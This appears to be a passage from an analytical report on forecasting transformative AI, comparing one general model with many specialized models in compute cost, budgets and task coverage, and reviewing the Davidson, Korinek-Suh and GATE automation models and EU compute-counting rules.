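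This conclusion follows almost directly from Barnett's assumption that a model that can learn any task takes nearly the same compute as a model that does only one. Under that assumption, sharing one model across tasks always takes less compute than using a separate model for each. But existing specialists mostly take far less compute than the largest general models.

Suppose the base takes 10^27 FLOP, a specialist trained from scratch takes 10^25, and an adaptation takes 10^24. The threshold is then

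10^27 / (10^25 − 10^24) ≈ 111 domains

With 50 domains, training from scratch would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about half as much as training the base and adapting it to each domain. With a thousand domains, training from scratch would take 10^28 FLOP, and using the base would take 2 × 10^27. The number of domains above which the base saves compute can be far higher than 111. Even if adaptation took no compute, a base trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would have to replace more than 200,000 specialists like AlphaFold 2 to save compute overall.

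The condition assumes that somebody trains the base model only to make specialists from it. In practice, companies train general models to sell as chatbots and coding assistants. Once such a model exists, its training compute has already been used, so a developer should adapt it whenever that takes less compute than training from scratch, even to make a single specialist. A forecaster can therefore leave the base model out of the ecosystem's extra compute if a company would have trained it anyway, but the specialists still can't appear until the base model exists.

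Whether sharing a base model saves compute also depends on how much compute the adaptations take. In the 100-domain example, suppose the base takes as much compute as the hardest domain. Sharing it saves compute over training every model from scratch only if the adaptations average less than about 10% of the base's compute. WizardCoder's adaptation took about 0.02% of its base's compute, but Code Llama's took 30%. If all 100 adaptations took 30%, the total would be 31 times the hardest domain's requirement, almost three times as much as training from scratch.

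A sensible developer would choose whichever method takes less compute for each domain. At 30%, the developer would adapt the base for the 13 hardest domains and train the other 87 from scratch, for a total of 8.3 times the hardest domain's requirement. At 1%, choosing this way would reduce the total from 2 to 1.6 times that requirement. These totals assume that the base transfers to every domain, but it wouldn't transfer to some, such as weather.

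### Whose budget pays

The dates so far are based on one project paying for all of the ecosystem's compute, but separate organizations could each pay for part of it. A bank, a biology institute and a weather centre can each train a model without knowing about one another. Training one model together would be much harder. The chips in a training run constantly exchange parameter updates, so developers usually put them in one data centre or a few with very fast connections. The partners would also have to agree on who owned the result.

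If projects have separate budgets, transformative AI requires at least one project with a large enough budget for the hardest domain, and enough training compute worldwide for all the domains together. The forecast date is when both conditions first hold.

The second condition currently looks easy to meet. Epoch AI roughly estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million NVIDIA H100s were operating at the end of 2025. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 30% of peak those chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, 300 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

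If the hardest domain needed as much compute as Grok 4, all 100 domains trained from scratch would need about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about 4% of the year's total, so the world could train them all even if it used most of its chips to run models for customers. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At the same 30% utilization, they would perform nearly three times the required FLOP in a year if OpenAI used them for nothing else.

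Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's total. It says the likely users of the rest include smaller language-model developers and makers of models for biology, robotics and recommendations.

With separate budgets, the 1.5-year delay for training all 100 models from scratch therefore mostly disappears, and the date depends on the hardest domain. The easier domains also come sooner than the table suggests. The 50th domain needs about a hundredth of the hardest one's compute, so at fivefold annual growth a leading project could train a model for it 2.9 years earlier. The table shows a gap of only 1.4 years because it adds the compute for the other 49 domains to the same total. The easiest domain could come 5.7 years before the hardest.

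But few specialist projects have a leading project's budget. If every domain had only a hundredth of the leader's compute, roughly the gap in biology, each would be delayed by about 2.9 years, which would cancel the gain for the 50th domain. Biology's small training runs may not be a fair guide, since data seems to limit them more than money does.

Separate budgets also mean that nobody is responsible for covering every domain. A domain whose customers have little money might never get a model, even if the world had plenty of spare compute, and a forecast that pools everyone's budgets would miss this.

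### Experiments and failed runs

The figures for training compute cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Before that, developers use a lot of compute to try out ideas at different scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the final run with this earlier work at three companies. OpenAI's figures cover 2024, and those for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they filed when they went public.

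| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. Denain and Wu counted each base model once, even if the company also released an adapted version.

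A forecast of one model can usually ignore the compute used for experiments. If the requirement and the budget trend both refer to final training runs, experiments cancel out as long as the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute stays steady. But the ratio can change. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 but probably used more on its development as a whole, an increase that a forecast based only on final runs would have missed.

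Experiments don't cancel out for an ecosystem, because its models may be able to share them. Treat OpenAI's share of spending as a share of compute. A single model for the hardest domain then takes 10.4 × R_n in total, of which 9.4 × R_n goes on everything except the final run. If 100 separate teams each repeated that work in proportion to the size of their model, the total would be about 117 × R_n, still 11 times as much as for the single model. If one set of experiments served all the teams, it would be

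11.3 × R_n + 9.4 × R_n = 20.7 × R_n

This is only about twice the single model's total, which takes five months to make up at fivefold growth.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Network designs and training methods spread easily between fields. Epoch AI notes that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, also improved models in biology and robotics. But a lesson about cleaning weather data won't help a team working on proteins.

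If later developers could copy what the leaders had learned, they should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their compute for final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern. MiniMax fits it, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. They consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems fair given that it covers three companies and has wide margins of error.

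Failed runs can affect the date of a transformation more than the total compute it takes. Suppose each of the 100 domains independently has a 95% chance of success on its first full-scale attempt. Repeating the failed runs adds only about 5% to the expected compute, but the chance that all 100 domains succeed the first time is about 0.6%. A transformation that needed every domain would almost certainly have to wait for some team to try again, while one that needed only 90 probably would not.

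### How the EU counts adapted models

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the possibility of serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Regulators therefore need rules for counting compute when one company builds a model and another adapts it.

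The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a company that adapts somebody else's model as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

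Few adaptations come near this limit. NVIDIA's extra training for ChipNeMo took about 1% of the compute Meta used to train the Llama 2 base model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that adaptations cross the limit only in exceptional cases, though the Commission expects this to become more common as companies use more compute for adaptation.

The rule applies only when a different company does the adapting. DeepSeek used more compute to turn its part-trained general model into DeepSeek-Coder-V2 than it had used on the general model up to that point. But the guidelines treat anything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, so a company could adapt its own base model into 100 specialists and they would still count as one model.

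For models that might pose systemic risk, the Commission counts compute as follows:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Compute that directly updates the parameters | Evaluations that only measure the model |
| Compute for generating private synthetic data, including examples the developer throws away | Compute for generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training compute behind any existing parameters the developer starts from | Training of the larger model, if the developer distils a smaller one from it |
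| | Failed experiments in generating synthetic data, and exploratory research that only teaches people something |

Counting a base model's compute toward each model adapted from it is a sensible way to classify one model, but adding up those counts across an ecosystem would give too high a total. Suppose a base model took 10^27 FLOP to train, and other companies adapted it into 100 specialists using 10^24 FLOP each. Each specialist's count includes the base model's compute, so the 100 counts add up to about 10^29 FLOP. The developers actually used 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, so the total is about 90 times too high.

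Distillation causes the opposite error. If a company keeps a large model private and releases only small models distilled from it, the counts for the small models leave out the large model's training run. The exclusions also leave out much of the experimental work that Denain and Wu found takes up most research and development spending.

The Commission's guidelines exclude narrow models, such as those trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play chess, transcribe speech or model weather patterns. A forecaster who used the Act's categories to list the models in an ecosystem would miss GraphCast and probably Evo 2. A better method is to count every training run once, whoever did it.

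### What specialists save in running compute

Even if a general model can do a job as well as a specialist, the specialist may be worth making because it takes less compute to run. Suppose adapting the specialist takes a FLOP. If each use takes c_G FLOP on the general model and c_S on the specialist, the specialist repays its training after

uses = a / (c_G − c_S)

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at NVIDIA, argues that most of the calls an AI agent makes to a language model are narrow and repetitive, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format, and that small specialized models could handle many of them. A small model here is one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The paper says that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30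 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that adapting it takes a few hours on a graphics processor.

Those figures give a rough repayment point. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP on a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 × 10^10 on one with 7 billion. Ten hours on one H100 at 30% of its peak speed is about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. So

1.1 × 10^19 / (1.4 × 10^11 − 1.4 × 10^10) ≈ 85 million tokens

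At a thousand tokens per call, that is about 85,000 calls, which a company making 10,000 calls a day would reach in nine days. More thorough adaptation takes far longer to save as much compute as it required. Code Llama-7B's extra training used 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take about 200 billion tokens to save.

A specialist saves less compute when the general model it replaces is a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 uses only 21 billion parameters on each token, so replacing a model like it with a 7-billion-parameter specialist saves 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, compared with 1.26 × 10^11 for replacing the 70-billion-parameter model. The specialist then takes 4.5 times as long to save as much compute as its training used.

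The paper describes how a company could replace a general model inside an agent it already runs:

1. Record the agent's calls to the model and the answers.
2. Remove personal and confidential information. For fine-tuning a small model, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough.
3. Group the calls into recurring tasks, such as extracting data or summarizing one kind of document.
4. Choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it on the recorded examples, perhaps training it to imitate the general model's answers.
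5. Retrain the small models, and the router that chooses between them, as the work changes.

The general model supplies the training examples in the course of its normal work, so collecting them takes almost no extra compute.

The paper estimates that specialists could take over 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, which imitates the staff of a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates computer programs by looking at the screen. All three agents are open-source. The estimates are judgements based on the kinds of calls each agent makes, and the paper reports no test of replacing the calls and comparing the results.

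Even if the estimates are right, the overall saving is much smaller than 10 to 30 times, because the general model still handles the remaining calls. If all calls are the same size and a fraction p moves to a specialist that is m times cheaper, the running cost falls to

(1 − p) + p / m

of what it was. The saving is about 36% for Open Operator if m is 10 and about 68% for Cradle if m is 30. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so savings on that scale are worth about four to ten months of growth.

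In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI's economic effects, developers divide their compute between training larger models and running more copies of existing ones. Specialists that need less running compute would let a company do more work with the same chips or use some of them for a larger training run, and either could affect when transformative AI arrives.

The paper also answers several objections, including that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better and so do better even at narrow tasks. The paper argues that the scaling studies behind this claim keep the network design fixed and ignore fine-tuning. It adds that agents break problems into steps so simple that broader understanding helps little.

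The contest programming results partly support that reply, since the small Nemotron with specialized training did slightly better than the much larger one without it. But the general model GLM-5.2 did better than both, and contest problems are far harder than most steps an agent takes.

If software can detect the specialist's mistakes, it can send the failed calls to the general model. Suppose the specialist uses a tenth as much compute per call as the general model and fails on a fraction q of calls. The average saving per call is then (0.9 − q) × c_G, so the specialist saves compute if it fails on less than 90% of calls. This calculation favors small models because it assumes that software catches every mistake without using any compute. Software can easily catch a badly formatted command, but a wrong figure in a plausible summary is harder to catch.

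*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey from later that year, similarly recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as reasoning that combines many facts, judgements that affect safety and work on very long documents.

Another objection is that a general model serves enough customers to keep its chips busy, while a specialist's chips may often be idle. The position paper accepts this concern and says the answer depends on the case, though it expects better scheduling software to help. If a specialist is ten times cheaper to run on a fully occupied chip, but its chips are busy 5% of the time and the general model's are busy 50%, the two cost the same per token. An ecosystem with a specialist for every small task would have many models whose chips are mostly idle. Some fine-tuning methods avoid part of the problem by leaving the base model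 unchanged and adding a small set of new parameters for each task, so many specialists can share one copy of the base on the same chips.

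## Forecasting models built on tasks

Adding up the compute requirements of a hundred domains gives one date for the whole ecosystem, but developers would release the models at different times. The first fifty could change the economy and speed up work on the rest. Three forecasting models allow for this by replacing Cotra's single requirement with a range of tasks, ordered by how much compute it takes to automate them. This gradual automation suits an ecosystem of specialized models, but in all three forecasting models a single quantity still determines which tasks AI can do.

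### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Tom Davidson modeled AI takeoff in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He defines takeoff as the period in which AI goes from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in a worker's brain, so office work counts in full and a plumber's work in part. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if firms could profitably reorganize their work to use AI for it within a year, and if there is enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

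He admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. About half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion goes to labour, so automating a fifth of that labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks and the effective compute needed for the easiest 20%. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four OOMs. He puts the full requirement at 10^36 effective FLOP, meaning 10^36 FLOP spent with 2020 algorithms, and the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32. He thinks anything from one to eight OOMs is plausible, because his clues disagree:

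| Clue | Reasoning | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of existing models | 10^27 effective FLOP, 300 times the largest run of the time, probably wouldn't be enough for 20% of tasks | Under 9 OOMs |
| Improvement between models | GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and crossing the gap might take two more such jumps | About 5 OOMs |
| Brain size | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute | About 2 OOMs |
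| Horizon length | Easy tasks might need ten seconds of thought for each piece of feedback, and the hardest ones a month | Over 5 OOMs |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Firms may not be able to use AI until it can do nearly the whole job | Smaller |

The brain-size clue is the least useful for an ecosystem of specialized models. It puts ability on a single scale, but an AI system can be far better than people at one task and very bad at another. Davidson points this out, and it is one reason he doubts the gap is smaller than two orders of magnitude.

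Next he estimates how quickly developers will cross the gap:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson expects that without help from AI, the product would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year at first, while developers can still increase the share of the world's chips used in a single training run, and by about 0.4 OOMs a year after that. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, closing a four-OOM gap would take eight years.

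A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks raises this to 12 years. Letting AI automate research on software and chips, and so speed up its own development, cuts it to five. Davidson ran the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the median time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years. It was under 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and over 12.5 in another tenth. The median is shorter than the time in his best-guess run partly because a low requirement for full automation rules out a large gap, and partly because in some runs AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

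Effective compute has since grown much faster than he expected, by about 10.7-fold, or one OOM, a year. At that rate it would grow by four OOMs in just under four years, even without help from AI.

Davidson also estimates that partial automation brings forward the date on which AI can do everything by about six years compared with Cotra's approach, because weaker systems speed up research and raise GDP. This may be the most relevant number in Davidson's report for an ecosystem of specialized models, since specialists in programming or chip design could supply some of the speed-up long before any single model could do everything.

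Davidson says in a footnote that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks could be one general system or many narrow ones working together, and that his model "sits better with the latter interpretation". He doesn't give a reason in the footnote, but it is probably because tasks in the model become automatable a few at a time, and there is no point at which one system becomes general. However, the model doesn't represent narrow AIs. It tracks the compute in the largest training run, so a biology institute that trained an excellent protein model with a thousandth of that compute would not affect the result.

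The footnote fits the model if the narrow AIs are all adapted from the largest model. Barnett pictures them this way, with the base model accounting for nearly all the compute and each specialist adding a little. The footnote fits much less well if the specialists are trained from scratch.

### Korinek and Suh's distribution of tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) begins by dividing jobs into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than the entries in official job descriptions. For example, an economist who teaches has to recall theories, plan a lecture, make slides, understand students' questions and notice from their faces whether they are following. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine tasks of this size, so they keep the set of tasks fixed.

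Each task has a complexity, preferably measured as the compute a machine needs to carry it out. Adding up a column of numbers takes very little compute, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a great deal, although people hardly notice the effort. An automation index marks the most complex task that machines can perform at a given time. Machines can do every task below the index, which grows exponentially.

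The share of tasks that AI can do then depends on how the tasks are spread along the scale. Korinek and Suh consider two basic shapes. In the first, a Pareto distribution, complexity has no upper limit:

share not yet automated = I^(−λ)

The automation index I starts at 1, and λ sets how quickly the tail of hard tasks thins out. If λ is 0.3, the share of tasks that people still have to do halves each time the index grows tenfold, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, and never reaches zero. In the second shape, task complexity has a maximum because the brain's computing capacity is finite. The automated share rises by the same amount each time the index grows tenfold and reaches 100% on a definite date.

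Wages depend on the shape because automation changes how thinly people and machines are spread. As machines take over more tasks, the existing stock of capital has to cover more of them, while workers crowd into the few that are left. Labour stays scarce as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is capital, L is labour and Φ is the automated share. With equal amounts of capital and labour, the tipping point comes when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital, it comes at 10/11, or about 91%. Beyond that point, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital.

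Wages can start falling before the tipping point. One of the paper's examples has ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that can't easily replace one another. In that example, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. Output keeps rising and ends up 11 times as high as with no automation.

Over time, people also save and build more capital, which raises wages again. Korinek and Suh simulate this race in four scenarios:

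| Scenario | Hard tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | An endless tail | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline | A maximum, reached in 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive | A maximum, reached in 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks automated quickly, then an endless tail | Collapse, then recover as capital catches up |

Output in the first scenario grows at about the pace of advanced economies over the past century. If task complexity has a maximum, output grows roughly ten times as fast, especially in the aggressive case. If the tail is endless but thin enough, wages still eventually collapse, even though some tasks always remain.

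In an ecosystem of specialized models, the most important specialists may therefore be those for the last tasks to be automated, which are also the ones developers are least able to build. Some tasks can also remain unautomated for legal or cultural reasons, since a society might want human judges and priests however capable the machines are.

A forecaster can't use this distribution directly to forecast training runs, because it describes the compute needed to perform a task, not the compute needed to train a model to do so. A small distilled model might do a job with very little compute, even if nobody could have trained it without a far larger model.

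### GATE's automation function

In *GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model of AI and economic growth, the automated share depends directly on training compute. The function has three inputs: T, the effective compute needed to automate all tasks; Δ, the FLOP gap in OOMs; and f_0, the share already automated at the start. With C for the compute behind the best available system and logarithms to base 10,

share automated = f_0 + (1 − f_0) × (log C − log T + Δ) / Δ

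This applies when C is between T / 10^Δ and T. The share is f_0 below that range and 100% above it.

Suppose full automation takes 10^36 effective FLOP, the gap is four OOMs and nothing is automated at the start. Automation then begins at 10^32. A run of 10^34 FLOP is halfway to 10^36 in orders of magnitude, so it automates half of all tasks:

(34 − 36 + 4) / 4 = 0.5

Each further OOM adds 25 percentage points, so a run of 10^35 automates 75%.

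Davidson's gap starts where AI can do 20% of tasks, while the gap in *GATE* starts where automation begins to rise noticeably, which could be read as 10% or 20% according to the paper. With f_0 set to 20%, the same run of 10^34 FLOP automates 60% of tasks instead of half. "A gap of four" can therefore describe different curves, so comparing forecasts requires checking which definition each one uses.

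Developers can also get more out of a model by running it for longer on each problem. *GATE* multiplies the training compute by a term for this:

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the largest training run, ι is the factor by which running compute increases, and m is between about 1 and 2. If m is 2, running a model with 100 times the compute has the same effect as a training run ten times larger. In the example above, a model trained with 10^33 FLOP could then do the half of all tasks that would otherwise need 10^34 FLOP, though the hardest of them would take 100 times as much running compute. The paper predicts that this substitution will stop after a few orders of magnitude, so a task that is far too hard for a model still requires a larger training run.

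### One run and a fixed order

According to *GATE*, all three models assume that AI trained with more compute can automate more complex tasks. Each model automates tasks in a fixed order as a single number rises. In Davidson's model, that number is the effective compute in the largest training run. In *GATE*, it is the size of that run, adjusted for running compute. In Korinek and Suh's, it is the automation index, which they compare to the growth of training compute and to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of chip performance.

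*GATE* is the strictest of the three about this. One planner, acting for the whole economy, decides how much compute to use for training, and all of it goes into the largest run:

growth of the largest run = compute allocated to training

The paper treats training as continuous, so each year's compute adds to a run that never ends. It defends this by noting that compute grows so fast that the latest additions outweigh everything before them, and that developers keep training models after release. This is a reasonable approximation for one company improving one general model, but it leaves no place for a second model with a separate budget.

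Every automated task also uses the frontier model, even if a smaller one could do it with less compute. According to a footnote, this will have "very modest quantitative implications". That is probably right for the compute used to run models, since the savings estimated for three open-source agents equaled only four to ten months of compute growth. But the footnote covers only the choice among existing models, not whether a specialist might do a task that the frontier model can't.

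No general language model has matched AlphaFold 2 at predicting protein structures from sequence, although Grok 4 took more than 100,000 times as much compute to train. If compute alone unlocked tasks in a fixed order, Grok 4 should be able to do this one too. The task takes little compute with the right training data and perhaps an enormous amount with the wrong data, so it has no single place in the order.

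In *GATE*, economic incentives can change when tasks are automated but not in what order. The paper acknowledges this, and also that treating complexity as the only difference between tasks leaves out important distinctions, such as the one between cognitive and manual work. The model also leaves out data, which could make its dates too early. Davidson's model leaves out data as well.

Davidson's model and *GATE* both still depend on a single training run. The corrected growth rates that moved Davidson's date to 2030 changed how fast the largest run grows, but not its role in the model. In July 2026, the version of his report on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still gave four orders of magnitude as the best guess for the gap. Epoch AI's documentation for *GATE* still described the same loop, in which investment funds more compute, more compute makes AI more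 capable, and automation funds more investment. Korinek has moved on to new scenarios with other economists, and their *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity still differ by orders of magnitude.

### A reviewer's objection to the gap

The FLOP gap, probably the most important input to Davidson's model, is meant to be the distance between the tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of his report thought that some of his evidence for the gap was of the wrong kind, because it shows how performance grows with compute within one domain, such as the improvement from beginner to champion at the board game Go. The reviewer rates this problem as high in severity.

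The reviewer argues that evidence from Go can be misleading in two ways. Only the very best players earn a living from the game, so the compute needed to go from beginner to champion covers a much wider range of skill than anyone pays for, which makes the gap look too large. But the gap can also look far too small, because a single game doesn't show how much harder other kinds of work are for AI, which had already passed the best people in many domains before it began to compete in others.

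The reviewer would prefer a map of intellectual work, an idea that goes back to Hans Moravec, who pictured AI's abilities as a rising tide. Each region's area would show the size of its market, and its altitude would show how many orders of magnitude harder the work is for AI than for people paid to do it. The gap would be the difference in altitude between the highest and lowest points.

The gap measured this way would probably be wider than Davidson's best guess. Extrapolations from successive GPT models suggest that some language benchmarks need about four OOMs more compute than others. The reviewer treats this as a lower bound, since benchmarks are less varied than jobs. Reinforcement learning for games and robots seems to need about four OOMs more than language modelling, and the two effects could add up to more than eight. The combined gap matters only if the hardest of those tasks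 have economic value. The reviewer thinks that a forecaster with several lower bounds should use the largest rather than average them.

The objection seems right about the kind of evidence, though Davidson did include some comparisons across domains and expected a larger gap between economic tasks than between benchmarks. A domain where AI learns quickly may still be hard to start in, as protein design would be for a model trained only on text.

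If full automation still requires 10^36 FLOP, but the gap between automating the easiest 20% of tasks and automating all of them grows from four to eight orders of magnitude, AI could do the easiest 20% at 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^32. Takeoff would last longer because it would start earlier. In an ecosystem of specialized models, specialists would have more years to do valuable work and speed up AI research before any model can do everything. How much they speed it up depends on how much compute it takes to automate AI research compared with other tasks. The reviewer sees reasons to expect this requirement to be fairly low: software can often check code automatically, benchmarks make progress easy to measure, and the work needs few robots or changes to workplaces.

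A wider gap would make takeoff slower than Davidson's model suggests, but the reviewer thought takeoff would quite likely be faster and sooner, because some new way of training or prompting language models might suddenly make them much more capable. Davidson's model can't represent a jump like that.

### Giving each domain its own compute

Davidson's model already contains a small version of the change an ecosystem would need. It has one set of requirements for tasks in the general economy and a slightly lower set for research on software and hardware. By the time AI can automate 20% of the general economy, it may be able to automate 40% of the research. But the same largest run unlocks both sets. A forecaster could have a set for every domain and also give each domain training compute of its own:

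E_d = τ_d × B + S_d

B is the compute used to train a shared base model, and S_d is the compute used for specialized training in domain d. The transfer rate τ_d is the value to domain d of one FLOP of base training, relative to one FLOP of specialized training in that domain. E_d is the compute that counts in domain d. It comes entirely from the base model's training if the domain has no specialized training, and entirely from S_d if the domain's model is trained from scratch.

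Each domain also has its own full requirement T_d and its own gap Δ_d. The forecaster applies the *GATE* function to each domain, multiplies the result by the domain's share of economic value, w_d, and adds everything up to get coverage:

coverage = w_1 × f(E_1) + w_2 × f(E_2) + … + w_n × f(E_n)

All the training has to fit within the available compute:

B + S_1 + S_2 + … + S_n = training compute

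If every transfer rate is 1 and nobody does specialized training, the model reduces to one with a single run, although the domains can still have different requirements.

This example uses invented numbers to show what the result depends on. It has two domains and 10^34 effective FLOP of training compute. Office work, done mostly in text, has 70% of the economic value, a full requirement of 10^36 FLOP and a transfer rate of 1. Laboratory work has the other 30% and a full requirement of 10^34 FLOP. The gap is four OOMs in both domains. The table compares putting all the compute into the base model with moving a tenth of it to a laboratory specialist.

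| Transfer from base to laboratory work | Coverage, all compute in the base | Coverage, a tenth in a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42.5% | 56.7% |
| 1% | 50.0% | 57.0% |
| 10% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| 100% | 65.0% | 64.2% |

When little transfers, the specialist adds 14 percentage points of coverage. A single run would need 3.7 times as much compute to match that, or about seven months of growth at the recent rate. When a tenth of the value transfers, the specialist adds barely one point. At full transfer it slightly reduces coverage, because the compute it uses would have added more in the base. A forecast of this kind therefore depends heavily on the transfer rate, which a model with one run doesn't include.

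The first FLOP of specialized training add the most coverage, because coverage rises with the logarithm of compute. If the data could support only 10^32 FLOP of laboratory training, or 1% of the total, coverage in the first row would still reach about 50%. The best possible split in that row puts about 30% of the compute into the specialist, which raises coverage only to 58%. A forecaster therefore doesn't need to know exactly how developers will divide their compute, as long as each domain gets a reasonable amount.

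The budget equation still assumes one planner. With separate budgets, each S_d would be limited by what a hospital or a chip company could spend, and the base by what the richest developer could spend. The base may also run into physical limits. *GATE* cites a 2024 analysis by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Specialists trained separately don't have to exchange data with one another, so many of them could keep using the new chips after a single run no longer could.

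The order of automation is also no longer fixed, because it depends on which domains people choose to spend compute on. A government that funded materials science could get that domain automated before an easier one with fewer customers.

A forecaster would have to estimate each domain's requirement and gap from a curve relating compute to performance on real tasks. Language and code have the best data for such a curve, while many fields have had only one or two large training runs.

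To measure transfer, researchers could train one specialist from scratch and another from a base model until they perform equally well, then compare the compute each one used. If training from scratch takes 10^24 FLOP and starting from the base model takes another 2 × 10^23 on top of the 10^26 used to train the base, then the base saved 8 × 10^23 FLOP in that domain and τ is 0.8%. The robot experiments on household tasks come close to this, but they compared two different starting points without measuring how much compute the better one saved.

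One number for algorithmic efficiency also can't describe both large and small training runs. The reviewer of Davidson's report cites a 2021 study by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol, who compared the transformer with an older kind of neural network on speech and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the 0.18 power of training compute. If that trend held over the whole range of run sizes, switching to the transformer would multiply effective compute by about 3 for a specialized model trained with as much compute as AlphaFold 2, and by about 29 for a model trained with as much as Grok 4.

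Davidson's weights and any based on current wages cover only work that people are already paid to do, though the weights look like the easiest input because governments publish statistics on wages and jobs. The reviewer expects that, before AI automates everything people can do, it will provide new kinds of cognitive work that they couldn't do at all. For example, AlphaFold has predicted 214 million protein structures. Nobody could have hired enough people to produce them in 2020, so under either set of weights that work would have a value close to zero.

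## From capable models to economic transformation

An ecosystem with 50% coverage may bring the economy much less than half the gains of full automation, because tasks depend on one another. A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis can treat more patients only until it runs out of surgeons and beds. The coverage an ecosystem needs to transform the economy therefore depends on how well more of the covered tasks can make up for less of the rest.

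### How uncovered tasks limit output

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly people change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. If one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, people use about 20% more of it relative to the other when the elasticity is 2, and about 5% more when it is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and even an infinite amount of one produces only a finite output if the other is fixed.

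*GATE*, whose automation function sets which tasks AI can do, combines those tasks with this formula:

T = (average of T_i^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

T_i is the labour, human or AI, that goes into task i. T is the effective labour of the whole economy, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

T = 1 / (average of 1/T_i)

Suppose the economy starts with the same amount of labour, L, on every task, so that T equals L. AI then covers a fraction f of the tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them. For those tasks 1/T_i falls to zero, so only the uncovered tasks still hold T down. The result depends on what the displaced workers do:

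- If they can't change tasks, each uncovered task still has L, and T = L / (1 − f).
- If they can move freely, each uncovered task has L / (1 − f), and T = L / (1 − f)^2.

| Coverage | Effective labour if workers can't move | Effective labour if workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at most 2 times | at most 4 times |
| 90% | at most 10 times | at most 100 times |

These are limits on effective labour, and GDP would rise by less. *GATE* combines effective labour with capital, such as buildings and machines, and with inputs in fixed supply, such as land. With an exponent of 0.65 on effective labour and the other inputs held constant, output at 50% coverage rises to at most 1.6 times its original level if workers can't move between tasks, and 2.5 times if they can. At 90% coverage, the limits are about 4.5 and 20 times. Unlimited AI labour would also need unlimited compute, so actual gains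 would be smaller.

The same formulas can be turned around to ask how much coverage transformation requires. On Cotra's definition, the economy doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times larger after a decade. The coverage needed for a 16-fold increase, with unlimited AI labour on every covered task, is as follows:

| Elasticity | Displaced workers | Capital stays fixed | Capital grows as fast as output |
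|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Can move | 88% | 75% |
| 0.5 | Can't move | 98.6% | 94% |
| 0.3 | Can move | 95% | 86% |
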